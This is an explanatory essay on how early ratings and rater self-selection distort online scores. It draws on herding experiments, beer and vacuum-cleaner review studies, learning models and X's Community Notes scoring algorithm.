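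Extra turnout doesn't fully explain the herding. Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, explains that the planted votes brought in more voters, but not noticeably different kinds of people. The share of up-votes shifted within groups of similar users, which suggests that people's opinions really changed. Herding appeared in politics, business, and culture and society, but not in economics, IT, "fun" or general news, and nobody has a convincing explanation for that pattern.

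Later raters may not correct down-votes on every site, either. *Your (social media) votes matter* (Sieff, 2017) reports that Tim Weninger planted up-votes and down-votes in the same way on Reddit and followed 93,019 posts over five months. *When Sheep Shop* (Lederrey and West, 2018) summarises the outcome as evidence of herding but not of correction.

### The same beer on two sites

Lederrey and West looked for herding in star ratings without planting any ratings themselves. They used two large sites for beer enthusiasts, BeerAdvocate and RateBeer, which both display a beer's current average and its latest ratings. Sometimes the first person to rate a beer loves it on one site and hates it on the other. If chance decides which site gets the high first rating, later ratings should be equally high on both sites unless people follow the first rating.

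They matched 12,890 beers with at least five ratings on each site. To make the scores comparable, they converted every rating to standard deviations above or below that site's average for the year. A first rating counted as high if it was in the top 15% on its site and as low if it was in the bottom 15%. For 254 beers, the first rating was high on one site and low on the other.

A beer's second rating was about half a standard deviation higher on the site where its first rating was high. When these beers were ranked by their second ratings, the same beer placed on average 18 percentage points higher on that site. By the fifth rating, the gaps had narrowed to about a third of a standard deviation and 10 percentage points. Beers with at least 20 ratings still had an overall average 0.28 standard deviations higher on the site with the high first rating.

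On the beer sites, the effect of a low first rating lasted as well as that of a high one. When a beer's first rating was high on one site and medium on the other, the site with the higher first rating was still ahead by about 0.17 standard deviations by the fifth rating. The gap was the same for beers that started medium on one site and low on the other. The beer sites average their ratings instead of subtracting down-votes from up-votes, so extra turnout doesn't by itself raise a score. The similar effects of high and low first ratings are therefore consistent with the idea that the news site's way of counting votes produced much of its asymmetry.

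If first ratings roughly follow a bell curve, the high and low ones are about 3.1 standard deviations apart. A gap of 0.5 in the second rating then implies a copying strength, h, of about 0.16, less than half of what Xie and colleagues estimated for Amazon and TripAdvisor. But steady copying at that strength would have cut the gap in the fifth rating to about 0.16 standard deviations, half of what Lederrey and West found. After 150 ratings, the averages should differ by only 0.05. The matched beers with at least 20 ratings averaged well over 100 ratings on each site, so a lasting gap of 0.28 is surprisingly large.

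People may follow an established score more than a single rating. Or some beers may have suited one site's users better, which would raise both the first rating and all the later ones there without any copying. Americans make up 74% of BeerAdvocate's users and only 38% of RateBeer's. Lederrey and West checked for such differences and found that, for the most common styles and countries, the higher first rating fell on either site about equally often. The check is weakest for the beers with the starkest contrast, because there are so few of them. All five Russian imperial stouts in that group had their high first rating on RateBeer. The study is good evidence that first ratings influence the next few, but its long-run figure probably includes some real differences in taste.

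### When influence makes a crowd less accurate

So far the question has been whether early ratings change later ones. A separate question is whether they make the crowd less accurate, and the experiments seem to give conflicting results on this.

Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, asked 144 people factual questions and let them revise their estimates over five rounds. Between rounds, some people saw the average of the others' answers, some saw all of the answers, and a control group saw neither. The groups were wise at first, but seeing other people's estimates narrowed the range of opinion so much that it undermined the crowd's wisdom. A narrower range need not make the average less accurate. If everyone moves halfway towards the average, the range halves but the average and its error stay the same, so agreement becomes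 a misleading sign of accuracy.

In that experiment, everyone answered independently before seeing anything, so nobody had the special influence of going first. But ratings on a website arrive one after another. Frey and van de Rijt (2021), in *Social Influence Undermines the Wisdom of the Crowd in Sequential Decision Making*, argue that this difference is crucial. Other studies had found that people improve a group's decision when they revise independent votes after seeing everyone else's. Frey and van de Rijt instead had people vote in sequence, each seeing the earlier votes, and compared them with people who voted alone. In their laboratory sessions, the majority of independent voters was right on more of the 25 questions in every session but one, which was a tie. In one session, the independent majority was right on 24 questions and the sequential majority on 17.

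Individual votes became more accurate on average even as majorities became less accurate. Suppose 15 people each have a 65% chance of answering a question correctly on their own. If they vote independently, the majority is right 89% of the time. Now suppose the first three vote independently and the other twelve copy whichever answer is ahead. Each copier is right 72% of the time, which is better than they would have done alone. But the majority is also right only 72% of the time, because the first three votes determine the result.

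In a second, online experiment, Frey and van de Rijt let up to 100 people answer the same question in turn. The crowd eventually corrected early mistakes on easy questions, but on difficult ones a wrong majority among the first few people could last through all 100 votes, according to the European University Institute's *When the wisdom of the crowd turns negative*.

### When errors correct themselves

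Van de Rijt's earlier work had suggested the opposite. He reasoned that an inferior option, meaning one that fewer people choose when they see no one else's choices, can keep its lead only if people go on choosing it at least as often as earlier people did. Suppose only 15% of people would naturally choose option A, but by accident 95% of the first group do. If the share choosing A in each later group is halfway between 15% and A's overall share so far, 55% of the second group choose it. With groups of equal size, A's overall share drops to 75%, so 45% of the third group choose it. The later groups follow the crowd, but too weakly to stop A's lead from shrinking.

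Van de Rijt tested this with seven choices between things such as wallpapers, pieces of music and imaginary election candidates. When people saw no counts of earlier choices, between 31% and 41% preferred the less popular option. He then showed other participants false starting counts that gave this option about 93% of the earlier choices. About half of the first hundred people chose it. After about 3,500 people, the option that most people preferred without counts had won a majority in all seven cases.

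Van de Rijt also re-analysed the music experiments and found that the song rankings were self-correcting when the experiments ended. He split each world's downloads into an earlier and a later half and compared the song ranking in each half with the independent visitors' ranking. In the first experiment, the average correlation rose from 0.63 to 0.78, nearly the 0.79 expected if visitors had chosen without influence. In the second, where the page listed songs by popularity, it rose from 0.57 to 0.66 against an expected 0.75, and in one world it fell. In a later study, Salganik and Watts had inverted the download counts partway through, so that the most popular song appeared to be the least popular. In both of the worlds where they did this, the best song again got more downloads than the worst among the second half of the visitors who came after the inversion, though in one world only by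 75 to 74.

These results are compatible with the original finding. Salganik and colleagues measured how successful each song was, which varied a great deal between worlds, while Van de Rijt measured the order of the songs, which increasingly followed quality. A site that displays only a ranking may therefore recover from a bad start sooner than one whose exact scores matter.

### What separates the two results

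Gelastopoulos, Analytis and colleagues (2024), in *The marginal majority effect*, found a condition that reconciles most of this evidence. Many people respond much more to which option is ahead than to how far ahead it is, so the chance that someone chooses an option can jump as its share of earlier choices passes 50%. Gelastopoulos and colleagues proved that if this jump is larger than the gap in the two options' natural appeal, the inferior option can stay ahead permanently.

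Suppose that when two options are level, 40% of people choose A and 60% choose B, a gap of 20 percentage points. If the jump is 30 points, half of it applies on each side of the halfway mark, so 55% choose A once it is slightly ahead, which is enough to keep it ahead. If the jump is only 10 points, 45% choose A when it is slightly ahead, and it soon falls behind again unless larger majorities sway people much more. An inferior option can therefore hold a stable lead of 55% to 45% without going on to win almost every choice.

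They tested the condition on 57 questions from three experiments. When the jump exceeded the gap, the inferior option finished ahead in at least one run on 27 of 28 questions. When it didn't, this happened on only 5 of 29. None of van de Rijt's seven questions met the condition, because the gap in appeal was large wherever the jump was substantial. Frey and van de Rijt's 30 questions varied in both jump and gap, and the inferior option finished ahead in at least one run on 12 of them.

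Inferior options won most often in an experiment by Macy and colleagues, who asked Democrats and Republicans about 20 social issues. Participants learned which party's supporters had agreed more with each statement so far, but not by how much, so a small early lead looked the same as a large one. On 19 of the issues, the party naturally less inclined to agree ended up agreeing more in at least one run.

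The test is persuasive, but its results are less clear-cut than they look. Some of the runs had only 100 participants, so a few of the apparently permanent errors might have disappeared if the runs had continued. The condition also concerns what people would choose independently, so if most people would get a question wrong on their own, self-correction leads back to the wrong answer. This problem matters more for fact-checks than for product ratings.

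For star ratings, the equivalent condition is that a one-star rise in the displayed score always raises the next rating by less than one star on average. The score can then settle at only one value, and early errors fade. The beer ratings easily meet this condition near the start, because a difference of about 3.1 standard deviations in the first rating moved the second by only 0.5. But a steeper response over part of the scale can create two values where the score settles, as in the simulations by Kontalexi and colleagues. A badge or colour that changes at a certain score might also cause a jump like the one at 50%, though none of these experiments tested this with star ratings.

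Even where errors fade, they may fade too slowly to help buyers, who act on the scores they see in the meantime. Self-correction may need hundreds of ratings, and most products never collect that many. Of the 45,640 beers that Lederrey and West matched across the two sites, only 4,051 had at least 20 ratings on both.

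## Early ratings that decide who rates next

Early ratings can distort a score even if nobody copies them. This happens through selection feedback, in which early ratings change what kind of people rate next and how many do.

Acemoglu and colleagues use a free, low-quality product to illustrate how reputation changes who leaves reviews. People's prior liking for such products, θ, is spread evenly between −1 and 1. People with a positive θ enjoy the product despite its low quality and review it well, while those with a negative θ review it badly. If people believe the product is excellent, nearly everyone takes it, and half the reviews are good. If they believe it is poor, only people with a positive θ take it, and all the reviews are good. A good reputation therefore lowers the score, as it does in Li and Hitt's model when early buyers are fans.

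The change in the number of ratings can have the opposite effect. A low score puts buyers off, so fewer new ratings arrive to correct it if it was low only by chance.

### Bad luck that nobody corrects

Suppose half the public likes each film of a certain kind, and one randomly chosen person rates each film. If that person likes it, a second person watches and rates it. If not, nobody else rates it. Out of four typical films, two get a single dislike and stay at 0%, one gets a like and then a dislike and scores 50%, and one gets two likes and scores 100%. The four scores average 37.5%, although half the public likes each film.

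Every rater in this example is honest and typical of the public, and three of the six ratings are likes, so the ratings are right when pooled. The films' scores are too low on average because a lucky film gets a second rating that may lower its score, while an unlucky film never gets one that could raise it. If the unlucky films also got a second rating, the scores would average 50%.

Le Mens and colleagues (2018), in *How Endogenous Crowd Formation Undermines the Wisdom of the Crowd*, analysed more than 80 million online ratings and found that items with high averages tend to attract more new ratings than items with low averages. The averages themselves may not be the cause, since a good film may also have a big advertising budget. But simulations showed that if people are more likely to rate items with high averages, average ratings will be too low, especially for items with few ratings.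 An experiment and large sets of online ratings both showed this pattern. As a result, items with few ratings also tend to rank lower than their quality deserves.

### The first review of a vacuum cleaner

Park, Shin and Xie (2021), in *The Fateful First Consumer Review*, compared the same products on two sites, as Lederrey and West did with beers. Park and colleagues used all 177 vacuum cleaner models that had at least one review on both Amazon and Best Buy as of 6 January 2015. For more than 30% of the models, the first review was positive on one site and negative on the other.

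Park says in *Faculty research*, an interview from the Darla Moore School of Business, that a product with a negative first review had an average rating 0.29 stars lower than its counterpart one year after that review. A product with a positive first review had gained 15 more reviews than its counterpart after six months, and 36 more after a year. Both gaps were still there after three years, though the gap in ratings had shrunk. Park and colleagues found the same pattern for toasters and digital cameras, and when they compared Amazon's US and Canadian sites.

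The gap in the number of reviews is better evidence of selection feedback than the gap in ratings. Part of the ratings gap may come from the first review itself, since a rating three stars below the others lowers an average of 20 ratings by 0.15 stars. Later raters may also have copied the first one. Neither effect explains why fewer people wrote reviews. Still, buyers may simply have been less willing to post after a bad review, as Moe and Schweidel found, and Park and colleagues could not measure sales directly.

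In *Measuring the Impact of a Single Negative Consumer Review*, Varga and Albuquerque (2019) studied a retailer that shows its newest reviews first, so the reviews shoppers see change as new ones arrive. According to a summary by ARF, an advertising research organisation, a single critical review of a technology or home and garden product made shoppers less likely to buy it and more likely to look at competitors.

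As with the beers, matching products across sites doesn't rule out every other explanation. If one site's seller packs a vacuum cleaner badly, the first review and many later ones will be worse there, even if no buyer reads the reviews. Ratings also stayed lower after a bad start. If only the keenest buyers had remained, their reviews should have been better. Perhaps people's tastes in vacuum cleaners differ too little for it to matter much which buyers remain.

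The experiment in *Beyond the Stars* avoids differences between sites. Participants chose either a safe alternative or one of two quizzes, which paid more if they knew the answers. One quiz suited people under 30 and the other people over 50. The researchers ran 14 separate markets, each with 15 younger and 15 older people who arrived in random order and saw the ratings so far. Of those who took a quiz, 97% rated it, so missing ratings from dissatisfied participants could hardly affect the scores.

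The ratings didn't change later participants' average earnings, but they did change who earned more. For each additional star by which the young people's quiz led the other, younger participants who took a quiz were 52 percentage points more likely to choose the one that suited them, and older ones were 27 points less likely to choose theirs, though the second estimate is less certain. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, but it follows directly from their model. When a market's early ratings happened to favour one quiz, later participants in one age group did better than those in the other.

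### Taking the average at face value

Selection feedback would do less harm if readers could correct for it. Besbes and Scarsini (2018), in *On Information Distortions in Online Ratings*, worked out what happens when readers don't correct for it and what they would need to know to do so. In their model, a buyer's satisfaction is the product's quality, Q, plus a personal taste, Θ, which the buyer knows beforehand and averages zero across the public. Customers buy if they expect more satisfaction than τ, the amount an alternative would give them, and all buyers report their satisfaction truthfully.

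Naive customers treat the average rating as the quality. Besbes and Scarsini proved that the average then settles at a value x that satisfies

x = Q + E[Θ | Θ > τ − x],

where the last term is the average taste of the people who buy when the score is x. Unless everybody would buy the product, this term is positive and the score is too high. Li and Hitt's ratings could err in either direction because they covered only the features that buyers discover after paying. Here the ratings also include the liking that led people to buy.

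If tastes are spread evenly between −1 and 1 and τ is 0, the equation gives x = (1 + 2Q)/3. A product of quality 0 scores 0.33, and one of quality 0.5 scores 0.67. The better product still scores higher, and Besbes and Scarsini proved that this holds in general for products that differ only in quality. But the gap between the scores is a third smaller than the gap in quality, because the better product attracts more people with little taste for it.

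Scores can rank products in the wrong order if tastes vary more for one product than for another. Suppose a third product has a quality of 0.2, but tastes for it range from −2 to 2. Its score settles at 0.8, above that of the product with a quality of 0.5, because the people who dislike it most never buy it. *Reviews and Self-selection Bias with Operational Implications* (Chen, Li and Talluri, 2019) likewise finds in its model that the upward bias is larger for niche products. A popular product can therefore score lower than a niche one simply because more people have tried it.

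Customers can correct the average by subtracting the typical taste of those who bought. In the example with tastes between −1 and 1, the correction is

estimated quality = 2 × average rating − 1.

If everyone uses this rule, a product with a quality of 0.5 attracts buyers with tastes above −0.5. Their average taste is 0.25, so the average rating is 0.75, and the rule correctly gives 0.5. Besbes and Scarsini proved that such a rule leads to the true quality for many common distributions of taste, if some people are always willing to buy. Customers don't need to know how many reviews there are. The total loss from buying mistakes grows at most with the square root of the number of customers, whereas with naive customers it grows in direct proportion.

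The rule requires customers to know how tastes vary across the public and how other customers read the score. If everyone else is naive, the product with a quality of 0.5 scores 0.67, and a lone customer who applies the rule estimates its quality at 0.33. Besbes and Scarsini give a different correction for mixed crowds, but it requires knowing the share of naive customers. Ordinary shoppers are unlikely to know either that share or the spread of tastes, though a platform with purchase records could estimate both. Naive customers do better among other naive customers, who buy more freely and so produce a more representative set of reviews.

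### When buyers can work out the quality

The customers in Acemoglu and colleagues' model update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, the mathematically correct way to combine evidence. A product is either good or bad, and customers initially consider both equally likely. Customers who can see the full history of purchases and reviews eventually learn which it is, provided the keenest customer would be willing to buy the product even if it were certain to be bad.

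Learning can stop if even the keenest customer will buy only when there is at least a 30% chance that the product is good. A run of bad reviews can push customers' estimate below 30%, and then nobody buys, so no more reviews arrive. This does no harm if the product is bad, but it can also happen to a good product, with a probability that a standard bound puts at no more than 0.3/0.7, or 43%. Fully rational customers can't prevent this, because none of them gains by buying a product they expect to dislike just to inform the others.

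If people keep buying, the next difficulty is interpreting the reviews. Suppose half of a product's potential customers are fans. If the product is good, 95% of the fans and 75% of the others would like it. If it is bad, 80% of the fans and 10% of the others would. Only fans buy it when its reputation is bad, and everyone buys it when its reputation is good. If all buyers leave reviews, the share of likes is as follows.

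| Reputation | Who buys | Likes if the product is bad | Likes if the product is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | Fans only | 80% | 95% |
| Good | Everyone | 45% | 85% |

A reader who sees the full history can work out the product's reputation at the time of each review, and therefore who was buying it. If the reputation was good, a like is 1.9 times as likely for a good product as for a bad one (85/45). If the reputation was bad, it is only 1.2 times as likely (95/80). The reader can weight each review accordingly, but must know the order of the reviews, the mix of tastes and how satisfied people must be before they click "like".

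A reader who sees only the overall share of likes can't make this correction. In the long run, a bad product with a bad reputation gets 80% likes and a good product with a good reputation gets 85%, so the two look nearly the same. If only 55% of the other customers liked the good product, it would get 75%, less than the bad one. A score between 75% and 80% could then belong to either, and customers might never learn which product is which.

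Acemoglu and colleagues proved that customers can learn a product's quality from a summary of its ratings if the scores a good product could get, whatever its reputation, don't overlap with those a bad product could get. The condition holds when tastes follow a bell curve or are evenly spread, provided the site shows how many buyers chose each rating and how many left none. This helps reconcile the result with that of Besbes and Scarsini, whose customers needed only the average rating. Besbes and Scarsini also assumed smoothly spread tastes, and customers in their model reported exactly how satisfied they were. Learning is most likely to fail when ratings are coarse and fans form a separate cluster.

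### How the display affects the speed of learning

Eventual learning is little use to a shopper if it takes thousands of reviews. Acemoglu and colleagues showed that the remaining doubt eventually shrinks by a roughly constant factor with each review. The rate is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how easily evidence can tell two possibilities apart:

rate = Σ μ × ln(μ/ν),

where μ is the probability of each kind of review given the product's true quality, ν is its probability under the alternative, and the sum runs over the kinds of review.

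Suppose the product in the table is good and has a good reputation, so 85% of its reviews are likes. A reader of the full history compares this with the 45% that a bad product would get from the same buyers, so the rate is 0.85 × ln(0.85/0.45) + 0.15 × ln(0.15/0.55), or 0.346. A reader of the summary compares it with the 80% that a bad product would get from fans alone, so the rate is 0.0084. Cutting the remaining doubt to a tenth takes about 7 more reviews with the full history, but about 275 with the summary.

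More information doesn't always speed up learning, however. If the site instead showed the share of all visitors who bought and liked the product, a bad product with a bad reputation would get 40%, because half the visitors wouldn't buy it. The good product would still get 85%. The rate would rise to 0.433, so about 5 more visitors would be enough to cut the doubt to a tenth, slightly fewer than with the full history. Lost sales lower a bad product's score on this measure, whereas they raise its share of likes among reviews.

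Acemoglu and colleagues also proved that more detailed versions of the same display always speed up learning. Customers learn faster when they see how many people gave each star rating instead of only the average, and when they see separate ratings for groups with different interests instead of pooled ones. Offering raters more options may not help, because people may then use the scale differently. In one of their examples, customers learned more slowly with three options than with a choice between like and dislike.

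These rates describe ideal readers who know the mix of tastes and make no mistakes. Real shoppers will probably learn more slowly, but the comparison still shows how much information a plain percentage can lose.

### Burying an item after a few ratings

Platforms can amplify selection feedback by how they rank items. *Hijacking online reviews* (2026), a simulation study, found that showing popular items to more people turned a few planted ratings into large distortions when honest reviews were scarce. The same ratings did much less damage once many honest reviews had accumulated.

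A fixed cut-off is easier to analyse. Suppose 60% of people like an item, and a platform buries it if most of its first raters dislike it. With three raters, this happens if all three dislike it (0.4³ = 0.064) or exactly two do (3 × 0.6 × 0.4² = 0.288), so the chance is 35%. With nine raters, it is still 27%. These figures assume that the early raters are a random sample of the public. If they come from a group in which only half like the item, the chance is 50% for any odd number of raters.

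| Early raters who like the item | Buried after 3 ratings | After 9 | After 99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 35% | 27% | 2% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 45% | 57% | 62% | 84% |

Waiting for more ratings reduces the effect of chance but not bias. In the bottom row, waiting makes the problem worse, because most early raters dislike an item that most of the public likes, and a larger sample reflects their dislike more reliably.

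### Checking after every rating

Many platforms update their scores continuously, so an item may have to pass the same test repeatedly. Suppose the platform checks an item after its third rating and every later one, and buries it as soon as dislikes outnumber likes. An item that 60% of people like has a 35% chance of failing at the third rating. If it passes, it can still fail later. For example, an item that gets two likes and a dislike in its first three ratings fails at the fifth if the next two are dislikes.

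Adding up all such sequences gives a 49% chance that the platform buries the item by the ninth rating, compared with 27% if it checks only once, after the ninth. In the additional 22% of cases, most of the first nine raters would have liked the item. If only half of the early raters like the item, repeated checks raise the chance of burial from 50% to 69%.

An item that is checked repeatedly must have enough likes every time. More ratings make it less likely to fail any particular check, but each new check is another chance to fail. If the checks never stop, the item that 60% of people like has a 59% chance of eventually failing, compared with 2% for a single check after 99 ratings. An item that exactly half of people like is certain to fail eventually.

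Crossing a threshold by chance matters less if the platform can reverse its decision. An item that falls below the threshold at its fifth rating may be back above it by the seventh, but only if the platform hasn't buried it where people can't find and rate it. Where crossing a threshold leads to publication, as in Community Notes, a weak item can instead be published by luck, because repeated checks give it more chances to cross.

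Hiding scores until an item has several ratings doesn't necessarily remove the influence of order. In another version of the quiz experiment, *Beyond the Stars* showed a quiz's average rating only once the quiz had five ratings. This stopped the first participants' tastes from steering the market, but average earnings didn't rise and the markets' outcomes didn't become more similar. Outcomes now depended on which quiz reached five ratings first. Across the experiment, 33% of the people who took a quiz chose the yellow one when they saw no ratings, but 63% did when it was the only quiz with a visible rating and that rating was at least four stars.

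## Who rates first in crowdsourced fact-checking

X's Community Notes program shows a note under a post only once enough contributors have rated it, and the post keeps spreading in the meantime. The people who rate in the first few hours therefore largely determine whether the note appears in time to matter. These raters are volunteers who choose which notes to rate. X's scoring model corrects for an uneven mix of viewpoints among them, but self-selection can distort the result in other ways.

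### From proposal to display

Community Notes contributors need an X account that is at least six months old, a verified phone number and a clean record. They can only rate notes at first. In *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X*, Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues (2025) explain that newcomers may write notes once their "rating impact" reaches 5. This score rises when their ratings match a note's eventual status and falls when they don't, which gives newcomers a reason to guess the outcome instead of judging the note.

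A new note starts with the status Needs More Ratings, and only contributors can see it. They rate it Helpful, Somewhat Helpful or Not Helpful, which count as 1, 0.5 and 0. X's software rescores the note as ratings arrive. If the status changes to Helpful, everyone sees the note under the post.

Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who work on the programme, report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* that a note effectively needs at least 10 ratings to get a Helpful status and 5 to get Not Helpful. Of the notes that still need more ratings, 54% have fewer than 10. Most notes are never published. A study by the research institute DDIA, reported in Fortune (2025), found that the share of English-language notes that X published fell from 9.5% in 2023 to 4.9% in early 2025. Some of the rest were presumably poor or unnecessary, so these figures don't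 show how many good notes X left unpublished.

During the pilot, X displayed the notes with the most Helpful ratings, regardless of who gave them. A large or motivated group could therefore get its own notes published. X now displays a note only if it gets enough Helpful ratings from contributors with different points of view.

### How the score allows for viewpoint

The scoring model predicts each rating as

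rating = μ + rater's leniency + note intercept + rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint,

where μ is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful. The software estimates all these numbers from the ratings alone, without knowing anyone's politics. People who tend to disagree about the same notes end up with viewpoints of opposite sign. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, give the basic rule for display: the note intercept must be above 0.40, and the note's viewpoint must be between −0.5 and 0.5.

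Suppose μ is 0.17, every rater has a leniency of 0.10, and contributors on sides A and B have viewpoints of 0.8 and −0.8. A partisan note has an intercept of 0.10 and a viewpoint of 0.45. Side A's ratings of it average 0.17 + 0.10 + 0.10 + 0.8 × 0.45, or 0.73, while side B's average 0.01. The plain average is 0.66 if nine of the first ten raters come from side A, and 0.37 if the raters are evenly split. The intercept is 0.10 in both cases, so the note stays hidden. The model removes the effects of an uneven mix of viewpoints and of unusually lenient raters in the same way.

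But if all the early raters come from side A, subtracting μ and leniency from their average of 0.73 leaves 0.46 to be explained. The note could be broadly helpful, with an intercept of 0.46 and no slant, or it could be the partisan note just described, because both would get the same ratings from side A.

The software chooses between such explanations by penalising large estimates. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs, 2026) gives the penalties as 0.15 times the square of an intercept and 0.03 times the square of a viewpoint. An intercept of 0.46 would carry a penalty of 0.032. The combination that fits the ratings with the smallest total penalty, 0.008, is an intercept of about 0.11 and a viewpoint of about 0.44. The software therefore attributes most of the one-sided support to viewpoint, and the note stays hidden until people from side B rate it.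 This keeps partisan notes off posts, but it delays excellent notes just as much if their first raters all come from one side.

X adds a small margin so that notes don't keep appearing and disappearing. A displayed note loses its Helpful status only if its intercept falls more than 0.01 below the 0.40 threshold. The outcome therefore depends slightly on the order in which ratings arrive. Suppose two notes have identical ratings and an intercept of 0.395. If the order of ratings took only one of them above 0.40 earlier, that note stays on display while the other remains hidden.

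Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Hyperactive Minority Alter the Stability of Community Notes* that the software normally stops rescoring a note after 14 days. Later ratings can't help a good note that had too few raters by then, or remove a bad one.

### What the score leaves uncorrected

The model uses only the ratings people chose to give. Suppose 60% of contributors on each side find a note helpful, and they are three times as likely as the others to rate it. Then 82% of the ratings from each side will be Helpful. Because the two sides rate the note alike, the model adds the extra 0.22 to the note's intercept. That is more than half of the 0.40 needed for display. If the same people rate only notes they like, their leniency estimates will absorb some of the error. But leniency is a single number per person, so it can't capture a habit that varies from note to note.

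Representing viewpoint with a single number is another limitation. People may agree about politics but disagree about a medical claim because only some of them know the research. If the early raters come from both political sides but share a misconception, that error also raises the intercept. This doesn't seem to have been common in at least one field. Miller and colleagues cite a study of notes about COVID-19 vaccines that found 97% of them entirely accurate.

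Contributors may also differ from X's other users, and the model has no ratings from people who never take part. X partly addresses this by comparing some notes' scores with scores from randomly invited raters, but these raters must already be contributors.

### Partisan choices about what to rate

*Birds of a feather don't fact-check each other* (Allen, Martel and Rand, 2022) studied the programme when it was still called Birdwatch. According to Mohammadi and colleagues, it found that contributors were more likely to judge posts negatively and rate notes as unhelpful when political opponents had written them. Partisanship often predicted these judgments better than the content did.

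The viewpoint term can correct for raters' habit of marking down opponents' notes, but not for people's choice of posts to challenge, because that choice determines which notes exist. The choice may also determine who rates them. If Democrats mostly look for errors in Republicans' posts, they will mostly see notes that other Democrats wrote for the same reason. A note's early ratings will then come largely from its author's side, as in the example where side A supplied them all.

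Nudo and colleagues found that raters also return repeatedly to posts by the same accounts. They used 18.2 million ratings of notes on posts by accounts with a known party leaning. As people rated more notes, the number of different accounts levelled off at around 427, compared with 970 when the researchers shuffled the accounts at random. Some of this may reflect whose posts people see in their feeds, but a rater who isn't pursuing particular politicians can still be a poor substitute for a randomly chosen contributor.

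The most active raters were also the most one-sided. Nudo and colleagues scored each person from −1 to 1 by whether their ratings tended to favour Democrats' or Republicans' posts. The scores of the most active tenth formed two widely separated groups, with a shift towards the Republican side. Chance can't easily explain this, because random variation should make people with few ratings look more extreme than people with many. But we can't infer motives from the score, because someone who correctly endorses a note on a false Republican post gets the same mark against Republicans as someone who endorses every such note.

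### How much the most active raters matter

Nudo and colleagues' full dataset covers about 184 million ratings by 1.3 million people from January 2021 to December 2025. About 20% of the raters gave 80% of the ratings, an average of about 570 each, compared with 35 for everyone else.

The researchers tested the influence of the most active raters by removing their ratings and rerunning X's software. Without the ten most active raters, 4,587 of the 152,565 displayed notes (3.0%) lost their Helpful status, and another 7,768 notes lost their Not Helpful status. When the researchers removed the 10,000 most active raters, 69% of the notes rated Not Helpful before or after the removal had that status both times. If the before and after sets were the same size, they would share about 82% of their notes.

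The paper gives these 10,000 people as about 0.007% of raters, but it mislabels a fraction as a percentage, and the correct figure is about 0.8%. Ten people are still only 0.0008% of raters, so a loss of 3% of displayed notes looks alarming.

The researchers did not report what would happen if they removed equally many ratings at random. If the ten busiest people gave 50,000 ratings each, their 500,000 ratings would be 0.27% of the total. Displayed notes in Chuai and colleagues' data had an average of 183 ratings, so randomly removing 0.27% would take away about one rating for every two displayed notes. Removing one of 183 ratings can change their average by up to 0.005, which may be enough to move a note from just above the threshold to below it.

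Random removal would therefore lose some notes too, but probably fewer, because very active people rate many of the same notes as others and so help the software estimate everyone's viewpoint. Nudo and colleagues don't report a random-removal test, so their 3% combines the influence of these particular people with the ordinary effect of having less data. Removing ten equally active people with balanced ratings could also help separate the effect of their activity from that of their politics.

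### Honest raters and missing ratings

Even if nobody rates strategically, the software can miss good notes when most contributors haven't rated them. Researchers can't easily use real data to measure how often this happens, because nobody knows how helpful a note truly is. So Truong and colleagues simulated notes and raters whose true characteristics they set, and ran X's software on the simulated ratings.

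In the first test, 2,000 honest raters each rated all 2,000 notes, and the software failed to publish only 1.3% of the helpful ones. In the second set of tests, 10,750 honest raters gave 1.84 million ratings to 20,000 notes, which is fewer than 1% of the possible ratings, and the ratings were spread as unevenly as they are on X. In the main results of these tests, the software failed to publish over 40% of the helpful notes, although the paper's discussion gives error rates of 30% to 40% for the mildest case.

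Besides having a different number of missing ratings, the second set of tests was larger, although Truong and colleagues found that size made little difference. The notes' true helpfulness also varied twice as much, with a standard deviation of 0.5 instead of 0.25. This should have made the task easier, because fewer notes would be near the threshold of 0.40. About 10% of the notes above the threshold would be within 0.05 of it, compared with 23% in the first test. The missing ratings are therefore the most likely cause of the increase, but measuring their effect would require a test that changed nothing else.

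When raters mostly chose notes that shared their viewpoint, the software left a larger share of helpful notes unpublished, and more of the notes it did publish were unhelpful. Both errors became less common when raters chose notes from the other side. Large differences in leniency were even more damaging, pushing the share of helpful notes left unpublished above 80%.

X's software also has a filter that excludes people whose ratings match a note's status less than two-thirds of the time. Switching the filter off made little difference to the results when raters were honest. Truong and colleagues found that a minority of dishonest raters could keep helpful notes from appearing.

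Not all these errors are serious. In the mildest case, the published notes were on average only about 1% less helpful than the notes that should have appeared, so most of the wrongly published notes were probably close to good enough. The main harm was that people outside the programme never saw some helpful notes.

### How display changes the raters

A note's raters also change once it appears under a post. Chuai and colleagues followed 43,782 notes that X displayed between late 2022 and mid-2024, and 30.2% of them later lost their Helpful status. In the four hours after display, notes received ratings faster than before. The rate jumped immediately by 17% for notes that kept their status and by 90% for those that later lost it.

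The notes that disappeared had also gained more net support after display than those that stayed. This is possible because the software looks for agreement between viewpoints. Suppose ten people from each side of the earlier example rate a note before it appears, and 30 more from side A and ten more from side B rate it afterward.

| Ratings so far | Helpful, side A | Helpful, side B | Helpful, everyone | Note intercept |
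|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before display | 8 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 70% | 0.43 |
| Four hours later | 34 of 40 | 9 of 20 | 72% | 0.38 |

The overall share of Helpful ratings rises, but the note loses its Helpful status. Without the penalties, the intercept is the midpoint between the two sides' averages, minus 0.27 for μ and leniency. Side B's average falls by 15 percentage points while side A's rises by only 5, so the midpoint drops.

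Chuai and colleagues found a similar split. After a note was displayed, raters whose past ratings resembled the writer's became more supportive, as did most other raters, while those with opposing views became more negative. The opponents gave only 7.9% of the ratings in the hours around display. When the researchers removed the opponents' ratings and rescored the notes, scores rose most for notes that had disappeared. They conclude that notes disappear more because of polarised rating than because of poor quality.

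Other explanations are possible. Removing a note's critics will usually raise its score, whether or not the critics are right. Many of the new raters may be followers of the post's author who didn't know about the note until it appeared. If such people were missing from the early ratings, their arrival could make the sample more representative. Because the software checks scores repeatedly, some notes will also have crossed the threshold by luck, and their scores would tend to fall back even if the same kinds of people kept rating.

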